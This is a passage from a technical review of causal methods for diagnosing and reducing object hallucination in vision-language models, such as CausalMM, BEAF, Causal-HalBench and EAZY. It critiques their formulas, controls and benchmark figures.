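On the COCO part of POPE, intervening on attention in both the encoder and the language model raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 78.63% to 83.70% on the adversarial split and from 81.10% to 87.13% on the popular split. On the adversarial split, intervening on the encoder alone gave 82.20%, and intervening on the language model alone gave 81.73%. Random attention was the best replacement on average, and replacing attention worked better in the language model's early to middle layers than in its later ones.

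The two improvements have different sources. On the adversarial split, the model wrongly said yes to 11.0% of absent objects, down from 14.8%, so it hallucinated less. On the popular split, that share rose from 9.9% to 13.9%, and accuracy improved only because the model correctly said yes to more of the objects that were present.

The popular result also looks odd next to the others. The splits differ only in their absent objects, so the model should answer yes for about the same share of present objects in each. Without CausalMM, that share was between 72.1% and 73.3%. With it, the share was 82.0% on the random split, 88.2% on the popular split and 78.4% on the adversarial split. The share varied by only about half a percentage point in repeated runs by Leng and colleagues, so chance is unlikely to explain these differences. Some setting may have differed between the splits.

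The adjustment can also raise accuracy over the baseline without removing any prior, by making the sampling less random. Zhou and colleagues' baseline was direct sampling, which draws each word at random according to its probability, so a model that gives the right answer a 73% chance answers wrongly 27% of the time. Suppose the run with random attention contains no information and gives "yes" and "no" equal scores. With $g = 1$, the adjustment then doubles the gap between the two original scores. A 73% chance corresponds to a gap of 1, and doubling the gap raises the chance to 88%.

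Always choosing the most likely answer would remove this advantage. Beam search, which keeps several partial answers and returns the most probable one, also removes much of the randomness. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared sampling with beam search on the adversarial split. LLaVA-1.5 scored 77.50% with sampling and 83.63% with plain beam search, nearly the same as CausalMM's 83.70%. The experiments were separate, but comparing CausalMM only with direct sampling cannot show how much of the improvement comes from the causal part of the method.

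Longer answers improved only slightly. GPT-4o's overall rating of them rose from 84.7 to 85.0. The conversation score rose from 87.7 to 88.8, but the complexity score fell from 80.4 to 80.0.

Zhou and colleagues also show a case where CausalMM fails. When asked whether a fridge contains strawberry-flavored yogurt, the model wrongly said yes both with and without CausalMM. Liu, Li and colleagues used the same picture in *Visual Instruction Tuning* and note that the fridge contains yogurt and strawberries but no strawberry yogurt. The model's error therefore lies in combining two things that are both in the picture.

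### Treble Counterfactual VLMs

In *Treble Counterfactual VLMs*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) draw a causal diagram with an image $V$, a text $T$, the fused information $F$ and an answer $A$. In an ideal model, $V$ and $T$ affect $A$ only through $F$. They attribute hallucinations to cases where $V$ or $T$ also affects $A$ directly. For example, a question about a banana's color might lead to the answer "yellow" without any use of the picture.

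To measure such shortcuts, they turn to the natural direct effect, which is the direct effect from the first section's kitchen example (0.10): the cause changes while the mediator keeps its original value. Here the mediator is $F$, so the natural direct effect of changing a treated image $v_*$ back to the original $v$, with text $t$, would be

$$Y(t, v, F(t, v_*)) - Y(t, v_*, F(t, v_*))$$

The formula in the paper is different:

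$$\text{NDE}(V) = Y(t, v, F(t, v)) - Y(t, v_*, F(t, v_*))$$

In this version the fused information changes together with the image, so the formula gives the image's *total* effect, which was 0.28 in the kitchen example. Removing it would remove real visual evidence along with the shortcut. The formula for the text has the same problem.

This is hard to avoid because a VLM has no separate component that holds $F$. Image and text information mix across successive layers, so a researcher would need to decide which vectors count as fused before holding them fixed.

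In practice, Li, Qu and colleagues estimate three directions in the model's internal vectors:

- For the image, they cover random parts of a picture several times, average the resulting vectors and subtract the vector of the intact picture.
- For the text, they have a GPT model write false versions of image captions and subtract the vector of each true caption from that of its false version.
- For the interaction between image and text, they subtract the vectors the model produces with no picture from those it produces with a completely black one.

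They repeat each measurement on 50 samples and use principal component analysis to find the direction that accounts for the most variation. While the model answers, they shift its image and text vectors along these directions at every layer and position, with a strength of 0.9.

The third estimate is a poor measure of the interaction effect. Li, Qu and colleagues define that effect by comparing a partly informative picture with an uninformative one, but a black picture also contains no information about a scene, so the difference measures how the model reacts to receiving any picture at all.

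The text direction points from true captions to false ones, and the published formula *adds* it to the text vectors, which should encourage hallucination. The actual shift may go the other way, because a principal component has no fixed sign and the formulas don't specify one.

The method nevertheless raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE's adversarial split from 76.03% to 81.70%. Most of this gain again came from questions about objects that were present, since the model still reported about 24% of absent objects as present. InstructBLIP's accuracy rose from 72.37% to 76.23%, about the same as with VCD (76.32%).

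MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open questions, gives better evidence of fewer hallucinations. The share of LLaVA-1.5's answers that GPT-4o-mini labeled as containing a hallucination fell from 64.6% (62 answers) to 45.8% (44 answers) after the shift. With 100 samples instead of 50, the share was 50.0%. More samples should make the estimate of a stable effect more reliable, so the best result may partly reflect chance on a small benchmark. Every experiment also used the same strength for all three shifts, so the results do not show which of them helped.

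### What it means to adjust for fixed weights

CausalMM's use of back-door adjustment has a basic difficulty. The formula averages over the values of a confounder, as with photographs that do or do not contain an oven door. But the priors of a trained model are part of its weights, which are the same for every picture. If the priors have only one value, $m_0$, the sum has only one term:

$$P(o \mid \text{do}(a)) = P(o \mid a, m_0)$$

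The back-door adjustment sum has nothing to average over here, and CausalMM never computes it. CausalMM sets the attention directly, and this intervention already cuts every arrow that leads into the attention. Back-door adjustment is for researchers who have only observations and cannot intervene.

The formula could be useful across many models trained on different collections of photographs. Their priors would vary, so researchers could average the effect of attention over those priors. Neither CausalMM nor its tests do this.

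A better defense of the method drops the adjustment and treats attention as a mediator. Suppose a word's logit is the sum of a part $p$, which the word would receive whatever the attention, and a part $e$, which depends on the model's actual attention. The normal run gives $p + e$, the run with random attention gives $p$, and the adjusted score is

$$(p + e) + g\,(p + e - p) = p + (1 + g)\,e$$

This is a sensible way to strengthen attention's contribution, and it needs no assumption about confounders. But it doesn't reduce the prior $p$, which loses influence only because attention's contribution grows. A strong enough prior can therefore still determine the answer.

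Zhao and colleagues make more modest causal claims for SAFE, a similar method that compares runs with and without image features. They use do-notation only "descriptively" and call their score a diagnostic heuristic. The score can be useful even if the causal diagram is wrong, as long as it separates hallucinated words from real ones.

### When attention carries the false cue

The same algebra shows why spurious visual features are a problem. The part $e$ contains everything attention contributes, both real evidence and misleading cues, and the adjustment multiplies both by the same factor.

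In the ocean example, "boat" may get its score from the water in the picture rather than from a text prior. The normal logits are still 3.2 for "boat" and 3.0 for "island", but with random attention both now drop to 1.0. The adjusted scores are 5.4 and 5.0, so the correction raises the chance of the hallucinated "boat" from 55% to 60%. A look-alike can cause the same problem, because the model has to attend to a papaya to mistake it for an apple. The yogurt case may be another example, since the strawberries and the yogurt are both in the fridge.

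Measurements by Zhao and colleagues suggest that this matters in practice, since hallucinated words also depended on the image. For captions of 100 COCO images, they calculated how much the image raised each word's log-probability. If hallucinated words came mainly from text priors, the image would hardly affect them. The average increase was 0.185 for hallucinated words and 0.211 for the others, and the measure correctly ranked a random pair, one word from each group, only 57.4% of the time. The other words seem to include many like "the", which need little from an image, so a comparison limited to objects might separate the groups better.

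One can defend CausalMM on the grounds that it targets priors and that no single method needs to handle every kind of error. On VLind-Bench, which measures reliance on language priors, CausalMM improved LLaVA-1.5 substantially, while VCD did not. This supports using CausalMM where priors are the problem, but the method doesn't help identify those cases. It replaces all the attention at once and gives one number per word, and we can't tell from that number whether the land or the water produced it. Replacing only the attention to the water would be more informative.

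### States the model never meets

Random attention may also disturb the model so much that its output reveals little about normal operation. Real heads often put much of their weight on attention sinks. Random weights remove this concentration and make the head mix information from all tokens.

Random attention is close to uniform attention because a head averages over hundreds of tokens, which cancels out most of the randomness. With independent random weights on 576 image tokens, the head's output typically differs from a plain average by only about 2% of the spread among the value vectors. Both interventions therefore replace a selective head with one that averages over the whole image. Rohrbach and colleagues retrained a captioning model with averaged features, which let it adapt, but CausalMM changes attention without retraining the VLM.

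Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined this kind of problem in general in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They tested three common ways of changing a network's internal vectors, and all three produced vectors unlike those that arise naturally. Such changes can activate pathways that normally stay inactive, so an intervention may produce the predicted behavior for a reason unrelated to the prediction.

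But Grant and colleagues also describe harmless cases, in which later layers ignore the unusual part of a vector, and they stress that the harm depends on the claim being made. The best defense of CausalMM is therefore that a decoding method only needs the second run to provide useful scores, which its results can test. Zhou and colleagues also observe that large language models are less sensitive to changed attention than vision encoders are.

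The reply is a weaker defense of the claim that $\ell - \ell_{\text{cf}}$ measures the causal effect of attention, because the size of the effect depends on the replacement. The choice of replacement also affected SAFE's score on MMHal-Bench, which was 3.55 when the second run had zeros in place of the image features, 3.22 with shuffled image tokens and 3.15 with random noise.

A more natural replacement would be the attention that the model produces for another real picture, as in the shuffle by Rao and colleagues. In their classifiers, this worked about as well as random attention for birds (90.4% against 90.6%) and aircraft (94.5% against 94.2%), but worse for cars (94.3% against 95.5%). Each borrowed map is at least one that the network produces in normal use, but it can still be unusual for the picture that receives it, since its peaks may fall on empty water instead of the island.

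## Tests that edit the picture

The researcher changes one object or region in a picture, leaves the rest alone, and compares the model's answers to the same question about both versions. Because the model computes its own attention from the edited picture, this test avoids a problem with random or borrowed attention, which can put a model into states it never reaches in normal use.

The choice of edit determines what the comparison can show. If a researcher erases a microwave and the model still reports one, the rest of the kitchen was enough to produce the answer. When a model falsely reports a microwave in a kitchen that has none, and stops doing so after the researcher erases the stove, the stove contributed to the error.

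### Erasing the object and keeping the scene

*BEAF* (Moon, Nam and colleagues, 2024) made 1,727 edited versions of 500 COCO photographs, removing one kind of object in each. A segmentation model outlined the object, and an inpainting model filled the gap with plausible background. Annotators then retouched pictures that still showed a shadow or fragment of the object, such as a cat's tail.

When asked whether the erased object is in the picture, a model should answer yes before the edit and no after it. The table shows how often two models gave each pair of answers.

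| Before → after | Name in BEAF | LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | Shikra (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes → no | True understanding | 32.6% | 52.7% |
| Yes → yes | Stubbornness | 61.3% | 31.2% |
| No → no | Stubbornness | 6.0% | 15.7% |
| No → yes | Ignorance | 0.1% | 0.4% |

LLaVA-1.5 therefore still reported 61.4% of the erased objects. In the POPE runs that Leng and colleagues used as their baseline, it reported only 14.8% of absent objects, even on the adversarial split. Erasing an object leaves the whole scene around it, while POPE's pictures contain only some of the things that usually appear with the absent object. Remaining traces of the erased objects may also account for part of the difference.

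This failure is hard to see in ordinary accuracy. LLaVA-1.5 answered 79.7% of all BEAF questions correctly, because most of them are about objects that the edit did not touch. For these unedited objects, Moon and colleagues count how often an answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. LLaVA-1.5's answers changed in this way on 5.6% of questions. In one picture, Shikra failed to report a book after the couch was removed, but reported the book after the book itself was removed.

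In *HII-DPO*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) search for the scenes that mislead a model most. They cover an object until a detector no longer finds it, then have the model describe the picture ten times. They keep the picture if at least five descriptions mention the hidden object. Their benchmark consists of about 800 pictures that misled every model used in the selection, so error rates on it do not show how often models make this mistake with ordinary photographs.

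Yang and colleagues also turn such pictures into training data. For each one, the model writes two continuations of the same description, one accurate and one that names an absent object. Training then raises the probability of the accurate continuation relative to the false one, measured against a frozen copy of the original model. Because both continuations follow the same text, the training signal comes from the sentence where the error occurs. They report up to 92% less hallucination than the original models on standard benchmarks.

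Erasing an object cannot show which other part of the scene misled the model. If a model still reports a microwave after researchers erase it from the image, it may be relying on the stove, the tiles or a text prior. To find out which, researchers have to change the things that appear with the microwave.

### Causal-HalBench: replacing a companion

Xu and colleagues draw a causal diagram with the image $X$, the question $Q$, the answer $Y$ and the co-occurrence bias $C$ from the training data. The arrows are $X \to Y$, $Q \to Y$, $C \to X$ and $C \to Y$. $C$ is a confounder because it affects both $X$ and $Y$.

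An edit sets the image to a counterfactual version $X_{\text{cf}}$, which cuts the arrow from $C$ to $X$. The average causal effect is the resulting change in the expected answer:

$$\text{ACE} = E[Y \mid \text{do}(X = X_{\text{cf}}), Q] - E[Y \mid X, Q]$$

Here $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the effect is a difference in accuracy. The arrow from $C$ to $Y$ remains because the edit doesn't change the model's weights. The comparison can show how much the learned associations matter when the picture no longer contains one of their usual triggers.

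To make an edited picture, Xu and colleagues choose a target object and a context object that often appears with it. They list objects that seldom appear with the context object, and Gemini, Google's family of multimodal models, picks the one that best fits the gap. Gemini also writes a description of the new scene. A segmentation model outlines the target, and the researchers widen the outline to hide the target's shape. The inpainting model FLUX then uses the description to paint in the replacement. In their example, a bear replaces the person on a pair of skis.

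After manual filtering, there were 1,387 edited pictures from 757 originals, with 9,709 questions. Three measures compare the answers:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{CAC} &= \text{Acc}(X, Q_c) - \text{Acc}(X_{\text{cf}}, Q_c)\\
\text{AAC} &= \text{Acc}(X_{\text{cf}}, Q_a) - \text{Acc}(X, Q_a)\\
\text{CHR} &= 1 - \text{Acc}(X_{\text{cf}}, Q_{\text{cf}})
\end{aligned}$$

$Q_c$ is about the context object (the skis), $Q_a$ is about absent objects that usually accompany the target (perhaps a backpack), and $Q_{\text{cf}}$ is about the replacement (the bear).

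Suppose there are 100 such pairs of pictures. The model finds the skis in 90 originals and 84 edited pictures, so CAC is 6 points. It correctly denies 150 of 200 absent objects before the edit and 170 after it, so AAC is 10 points. It finds the bear in 92 edited pictures, so CHR is 8%. The real results, in percent, were:

| Model | Context object found, before → after | CAC | Absent object denied, before → after | AAC | CHR |
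|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 90.9 → 86.4 | 4.5 | 81.1 → 82.2 | 1.1 | 6.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 82.8 → 79.2 | 3.6 | 94.8 → 95.0 | 0.2 | 14.4 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 91.0 → 85.6 | 5.4 | 75.2 → 85.4 | 10.2 | 7.4 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 89.8 → 86.6 | 3.2 | 78.1 → 80.9 | 2.8 | 14.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 88.9 → 86.1 | 2.8 | 72.4 → 79.5 | 7.1 | 29.3 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 81.8 → 77.9 | 3.8 | 93.7 → 94.0 | 0.3 | 14.4 |
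| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.0 → 68.2 | 1.8 | 97.6 → 98.1 | 0.5 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.1 → 75.5 | 3.6 | 91.0 → 92.5 | 1.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.9 → 73.8 | 8.1 | 87.4 → 87.7 | 0.3 | 21.4 |

Only AAC measures object hallucination in the usual sense. Kimi-VL wrongly reported 24.8% of the absent objects before the edit and 14.6% after it, so replacing a single companion object removed about two-fifths of these errors. But six of the nine models improved by at most 1.5 percentage points. Some had little room to improve. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, wrongly reported only 2.4% of the absent objects before the edit. The edit also leaves the rest of the scene in place, and a snowy slope may suggest a backpack even without a skier.

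Despite its name, the "counterfactual object hallucination rate" (CHR) measures how often a model misses objects that are in the picture. Xu and colleagues interpret a high rate as a sign of spurious correlation. A comparison with ordinary objects weakens this interpretation. GPT-4o missed 12.4% of the out-of-place objects but 20.9% of the context objects in unedited photographs, and five other models also did better on the out-of-place objects. The painted-in objects may be larger or clearer. InternVL2.5 fits the interpretation better, since it missed 29.3% of the out-of-place objects and 11.1% of the ordinary ones.

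The caption results show a different trend from AAC. All nine models falsely confirmed fewer of the target's usual companions after the edit, but the seven open models hallucinated more in their captions of edited pictures. For example, Qwen2.5-VL's CHAIR_S was 44.1% for the whole collection and 54.7% for the edited pictures alone. The models may have named the erased target or misidentified the painted object, and CHAIR does not separate these errors from hallucinations of objects that the scene suggests.

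### Which objects bring the frisbee

In *Who Brings the Frisbee*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) investigated which real objects in a picture lead a model to describe objects that are not there. Their starting example was a picture of a boy running across a grassy field, in which InstructBLIP described a nonexistent frisbee. In InstructBLIP's descriptions of AMBER images, the real objects that most often accompanied a hallucinated one were trees (60 cases), water (52), sky (32), beaches (31) and roads (31). One pair was a real tree and a hallucinated bicycle. The most common hallucinated words were "people", "person" and "car".

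These counts do not prove that trees cause hallucinations. Trees and water are common in outdoor photographs, and longer captions tend to include more background and more errors. Huang and colleagues therefore tried several interventions on InstructBLIP and another model, mPLUG-Owl2. The table shows the results for InstructBLIP, in percent.

| Intervention | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER coverage | COCO CHAIR_S | COCO recall |
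|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 52.4 | 58.6 | 73.1 |
| Remove the suspected object | 11.7 | 56.8 | 48.8 | 75.9 |
| Paste in a rabbit | 5.5 | 47.8 | 40.4 | 68.5 |
| Ask for the foreground, then the background | 5.6 | 53.2 | 27.4 | 68.7 |
| Change internal vectors | 8.1 | 52.7 | 50.7 | 72.4 |

Removing the suspected object is the most direct test of their hypothesis, and the results are mixed. CHAIR_S fell on COCO, though it hardly changed for mPLUG-Owl2. CHAIR rose on AMBER, from 9.0% to 12.9% for mPLUG-Owl2. Huang and colleagues suggest that removing a large object leaves remnants that cause new errors.

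The rabbit worked better. With a small one pasted into the top left corner, InstructBLIP described a boy running across the field with a white rabbit in the background and did not mention a frisbee. On AMBER, the figures for CHAIR and coverage imply roughly 46% fewer false objects but only 9% fewer real ones, so the improvement cannot come only from listing fewer objects.

However, the grass is still in the picture, so the rabbit test does not show that the grass caused the model to mention a frisbee. The rabbit may weaken the grass's influence, or just give the model something else to write about. A further test on COCO with mPLUG-Owl2 suggests that the scene's associations play a role. CHAIR_S fell from 60.2% to 44.8% when the pasted object came from an unrelated category, such as a bird in a kitchen, but only to 55.4% when it came from a related one. Pasting has a drawback as a remedy,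 because the caption may mention a rabbit that is not in the user's photograph.

Two of the interventions do not edit the picture. The two-step prompt gave the lowest CHAIR_S in the table and kept coverage on AMBER. The other intervention, which changes internal vectors, had a smaller effect. It takes the values that differ most between hallucinated and accurate responses and replaces part of them with averages from similar accurate responses.

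Huang and colleagues also define a total causal effect as the share of pictures for which an intervention reduces hallucination:

$$\text{TCE} = E\big[\mathbb{1}\{H(A) > H(A')\}\big]$$

$H$ is the hallucination score, and $A$ and $A'$ are the responses before and after the intervention. This measure counts improvements but leaves out cases that get worse. If a model samples its words at random, even an intervention with no effect would score above zero, because some second responses would be better by chance.

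### The region behind a phrase

A radiology report makes many claims about one X-ray, and each may rest on a different region. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests each claim separately with a method called CLEAR. CLEAR splits the report into short phrases, and a second model locates the region each phrase seems to describe. CLEAR then blurs that region and has the original model write the report again.

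If $c_i$ is the original phrase and $S(R'_i)$ the set of phrases in the new report, the phrase's persistence is its similarity to the closest new phrase:

$$p_i = \max_{c' \in S(R'_i)} \text{sim}(c_i, c')$$

Suppose the first report mentions fluid at the base of the right lung. If the claim reappears almost word for word after CLEAR blurs that area, $p_i$ is close to 1, and the model probably did not need the area to make the claim.

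True claims can also persist after the blur. "No pleural effusion", for example, can survive because blurring a healthy lung doesn't add fluid. CLEAR therefore combines persistence with other clues, including changes in wording and in an image-text model's score for how well the phrase matches the picture. Phrases that deny a finding or call something normal still accounted for 79.6% of its false alarms and 87.4% of the hallucinations it missed.

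For reports by the medical model MedGemma on a large chest X-ray collection, CLEAR reached an AUROC of 79.8%, compared with 76.6% for the best rival method. Replacing the blur with a mask, an average gray value or noise changed the AUROC by less than 0.2 points. The type of edit therefore seems to matter little, but CLEAR also uses information that needs no edit, such as whether a phrase is a positive claim and how well it matches the original image. Testing a detector with only that information would show how much the edits contribute.

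Zou and colleagues report that the response to the edit was weak in 39.4% of false alarms and 32.7% of missed hallucinations, but not what share of all phrases was insensitive to the image. They state that their method does not establish formal causal attribution.

*ModaLens* (2026) measured changes in whole answers instead of phrases. It replaced each X-ray with one from another study, usually of the same patient, and asked MedGemma-27B the same 14 questions. When the model also had the written radiology report, 4.26% of its answers changed, compared with 20.94% without the report. Many answers should stay the same, since two X-rays of one patient often show the same condition. The difference between the two rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone, and it shows that a written report makes the model less sensitive to the picture.

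An earlier method from the same group shows why a claim that disappears is not necessarily true. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Correction in Medical VLMs via Counter-Evidence Verification*, black out the region behind each positive finding and combine the result with a separate check of the facts. This gives four cases:

| | Claim disappears | Claim persists |
|---|---|---|
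| Claim is correct | Supported by the region | Correct without needing the region |
| Claim is wrong | The region misled the model | The error comes from elsewhere |

A look-alike belongs in the lower left cell. If a model mistakes a papaya for an apple, covering the papaya removes the apple from the answer, just as covering a real apple would. A test based only on persistence would therefore miss many errors caused by spurious visual features. In the medical experiments, adding the persistence test to the factual check raised the detector's F1 only from 0.599 to 0.611.

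The same method also rewrites the sentences it flags. The rewriting lowered CHAIR_I from 49.1% to 38.7% for InternVL-8B's reports on the large chest X-ray collection.

### When the edit itself changes the answer

An inpainting model can leave part of an object behind or paint in something new. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) ran an object detector on 100 edited pictures, and the detector still found the erased object in 20 of them. Excluding those 20 pictures lowered the average measure of reliance on context across 30 models from 0.274 to 0.228 but hardly changed the ranking of the models. Traces of the object can therefore exaggerate the influence of context without invalidating comparisons between models.

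Xu and colleagues checked their edits by using CLIP to score how well each edited region matched an object's name. The target's score fell from 26.5 to 22.4 after the edit. The replacement object had scored 20.6 in the same regions before the edit, when it was absent. The target's final score was therefore only slightly above that of an absent object, possibly because traces of the target remained or the surroundings still suggested it.

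A placebo edit measures how much editing alone changes the model's answer. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* repainted background patches with no labeled object and measured the change in the log-odds of the answer, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The typical change was 0.32 to 0.41 in two models, compared with 2.8 to 3.8 for erasing the object in question. A shift of 0.35 would move a probability of 50% to 59%, and a shift of 3 would move it to 95%.

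Side effects of this size hardly matter for BEAF, where the object in question disappears, but they could matter for the smaller effects in Causal-HalBench. If every placebo shift went against the correct answer, an accuracy of 90% could fall to about 86%, which is close to many of the CAC values. In practice, shifts in both directions would partly cancel. Causal-HalBench would still be more convincing with a control that replaces the skier with another skier, which would be the same kind of edit but keep the usual companion.

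Other checks give mixed evidence on how much artifacts matter. *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026) pasted objects back into their own pictures, which adds only editing marks, and the models performed about as well as on untouched pictures. But *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* (2026) found that repainted regions can lead to wrong objects and attributes in captions even when they look natural. Captions may be more sensitive because a model writing one has more chances to mention a flaw than a model answering a question about a single object.

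Another problem with large edits is that they change the scene as well as the object. Removing a couch may also remove most of the evidence that the room is a living room. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) therefore excludes objects that cover more than 30% of the picture. This limits changes to the scene, but it also prevents the method from testing large features such as a field or a beach, which were among the main suspected spurious features in the frisbee study.

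### Comparing photographs without editing them

SpurLens, by Hosseini and colleagues, compares photographs with and without a cue instead of editing them, so it avoids editing artifacts. GPT-4 suggests the cues, and an object detector ranks real photographs by how clearly they show each one.

The cues affect the recognition of real objects too. GPT-4o-mini recognized 88.0% of the COCO objects in photographs with the strongest cue and 67.6% in photographs without it. Its rate of falsely reporting absent objects was 11.2% with the cue and 1.4% without it. Such photographs can differ in more than the cue, so they have different weaknesses from edits. The evidence that a cue influences the model is therefore stronger when the cue matters in both kinds of test.

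Hosseini and colleagues also tried to remove the cues' influence with prompts. Asking Qwen2-VL to describe the picture first reduced its false reports in the presence of a cue from 9.5% to 4.0%, but also reduced its recognition of real objects without the cue from 91.9% to 82.3%. Telling LLaVA-1.6 to avoid misleading background cues increased its false reports from 12.5% to 24.6%.

### Closed models and hidden paths

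Editing and sorting photographs also work on closed models. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) removed essential parts of objects and tested five proprietary and five open models, which often reported the missing part as visible. Its collection is small, so it shows that the problem exists in these models but not how common it is.

Such tests measure a total effect, so the stove's influence on "microwave" may come partly through the word "kitchen". Giving the model the edited picture and the opening of the original caption isolates the direct effect.

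Even then, the stove's influence could arise in the vision encoder, the language model's attention or a later layer, and the pair of answers would be the same. On an open model, researchers can use the edited picture as the second run in activation patching, which tests the parts of the model between the picture and the answer.

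## Tests that erase image regions or image tokens

In an open model, researchers can use the model's attention to choose what to erase. If a caption mentions a microwave that is not in the picture, they start with the image tokens that this word attended to most, which might cover the stove, a pale patch on the worktop or something less obvious. They erase these tokens, or paint over the matching patches, and have the model describe the picture again to test whether they caused the error. High attention alone is weak evidence of a cause, so here it is used only to choose which tokens to test.

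### Zeroing the most attended tokens

Che and colleagues built their method, EAZY, on this test. They first looked for a layer in which attention falls on the correct object, by measuring how much of a real object's image attention fell inside the box annotators had drawn around it in 500 COCO images. In LLaVA-1.5 (7B), the share was above 55% from layer 10 to layer 25 and highest in layer 15, so EAZY uses layer 15's attention weights, averaged over its heads.

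In its caption for the fruit stand picture from the first section, LLaVA-1.5 reported apples and oranges that were not there. Che and colleagues took the image tokens that received the most attention for these words, 14 in all, and replaced them with vectors of zeros. The new caption did not mention apples or oranges, but it did mention kiwis, which were in the picture. They then searched for the smallest set of tokens they could erase to get the same effect and found that three were enough, all on the lower part of a papaya.

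In normal use, nobody tells the method which objects are hallucinated, so EAZY has to find out:

1. The model describes the picture, and a parser extracts the object words.
2. For each object word, real or not, EAZY finds the five image tokens with the highest attention weights.
3. It sets all these tokens to zero, and the model describes the picture again.
4. EAZY treats every object that is missing from the second description as hallucinated.
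5. It restores the image tokens, zeroes only those that belong to the missing objects, and has the model write the final description.

If the first description of the kitchen mentions a stove, a worktop and a microwave, but the second leaves out the microwave, EAZY restores the tokens for the stove and the worktop. It keeps the five tokens for the microwave at zero.

Che and colleagues tested the effect on 200 COCO images in which LLaVA reliably hallucinates. GPT-4o flagged the errors, and people identified 284 hallucinated objects and 333 real ones. Zeroing the top five tokens for each hallucinated word removed 74.17% of the hallucinated objects and left 68% of the images with none. Zeroing eight tokens per word removed about 80%. Doing the same to real objects removed only about 10% of them.

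EAZY is less selective as a detector. It classified 78.8% of the objects correctly, and the published figures imply that it flagged about 73% of the hallucinated objects and 17% of the real ones. The real objects it wrongly flags tend to be small or near the edge of the image. In one image, the erased tokens covered an entire baseball. In another, the model split the word "microwave" into three pieces, each with its own five image tokens, and a real microwave at the edge of the image disappeared from the caption. *SeeMe* (2026) argues more generally that aggressive suppression can discard useful visual evidence.

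On 500 randomly chosen COCO images, EAZY zeroed an average of nine of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens and lowered CHAIR_S from 49.6% to 38.8%. The drop was larger for Shikra, from 55.8% to 26.6%, and smaller for LLaVA-NeXT, from 32.8% to 26.8%. Che and colleagues don't report recall or caption length with these scores, so some of the improvement may come from captions that mention fewer objects. On POPE, EAZY's average accuracy was 84.97%, compared with 81.38% for greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next word, and 84.66% for plain beam search.

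*Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (Che, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the same work, adds results on MME, a general benchmark. The score fell slightly, from 1,510.7 to 1,496.2. The time per image rose from 3.6 to 9.5 seconds because the model writes three descriptions.

### The missing control

The 74% is hard to interpret without knowing how many hallucinated objects would disappear after zeroing five random tokens. Any edit to the image can change an early word in the caption. The rest of the caption may then change too and never mention a microwave, even if the erased tokens had nothing to do with microwaves.

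Che and colleagues do not report this control. One of their experiments has a condition called "random", but it randomizes only the replacement token. Replacing image tokens with zeros removed 74.2% of the hallucinated objects, compared with 66.7% for the average of all image tokens, 63.3% for a randomly chosen token from elsewhere in the image, and 61.3% for a neighboring token. The experiment made all four replacements at the same five most attended positions, so it cannot show whether the choice of positions matters.

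The comparison with real objects only partly solves the problem. A stove may cover dozens of patches, so the model can still recognize it after losing eight. A hallucinated object may have much weaker support, and the model may have chosen the word by a narrow margin. Even an unrelated edit could then remove the word.

Other researchers have erased random tokens, but they measured the effect on objects that were in the picture. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024), erasing an object's tokens made the model worse at identifying it than erasing a similar number of random tokens did. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that even the heaviest of five random erasure settings lowered the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA in classifying objects only from 58.1% to 55.4%. Random erasure therefore has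 little effect on how well models identify objects that are in the picture, but it may affect hallucinated objects more.

### What the noise test attributes to the image

Che and colleagues also estimated what share of hallucinations comes from the image. They added Gaussian noise to the same 200 images until little of the content remained. The model still named 20% of the original hallucinated objects, and EAZY could not remove 43% of those when the images were clear. Che and colleagues attribute the 80% that disappeared under noise to visual bias, the 8.6% (43% of 20%) that survived both noise and EAZY to the language prior, and the remaining 11.4% to other factors.

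But the 80% includes every object that disappeared under noise, whatever the reason. As Che and colleagues note, noise makes the model write shorter captions, and these have room for fewer objects. Noise also hides objects that usually appear with the one the model named, as well as objects that look like it. If the model inferred the microwave from the stove, the microwave may disappear from the caption when noise hides the stove. It would then count as visual bias, although Che and colleagues list co-occurrence under the language prior.

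The model named the hallucinated objects in this 11.4% even when noise hid most of the picture, but zeroing a few image tokens in the clear picture removed them. They make up 57% of the hallucinated objects that the model still named under the noise. If EAZY removed 74% of all hallucinated objects, it removed about 78% of those the model no longer named under the noise.

If the survivors do not depend on the image, more than half of them disappeared for no visual reason, and 57% is a rough substitute for the missing control. That figure may be too high, because noise also makes the model name common objects more often, so the same word could have a visual source in the clear picture and a different source in the noisy one. Still, a gap of about 20 percentage points is much smaller than the 70-point gap between hallucinated and real objects.

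### Hallucinations that survive a mask

Wang and colleagues used a similar erasure in *Same Attention, Different Truths* to sort hallucinations into types. They had LLaVA-1.5 (7B) describe 500 randomly chosen COCO images and first tracked where object words attend. Most of the attention goes to text in layers 3 to 19, to the image in layers 20 to 27, and to text again in the last layers.

The earlier finding that image attention is similar for real and hallucinated objects comes from layers 20 to 27. Wang and colleagues found the same similarity in LLaVA-1.5 (13B), Shikra and Qwen2-VL, each in its own range of layers.

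For each hallucinated word, the researchers averaged the attention to each image token across layers 20 to 27, masked the image patches with the highest averages, and had the model write a new caption. The word disappeared in about two thirds of cases. They call these cases visual uncertainty, because the masked regions were often blurry or ambiguous, such as a round, ceramic-looking area that the model had called a bowl. In the other third, the word reappeared and the model's attention for it shifted to another region. They attribute these cases to a contextual prior, as when a model adds a microwave to a kitchen description.

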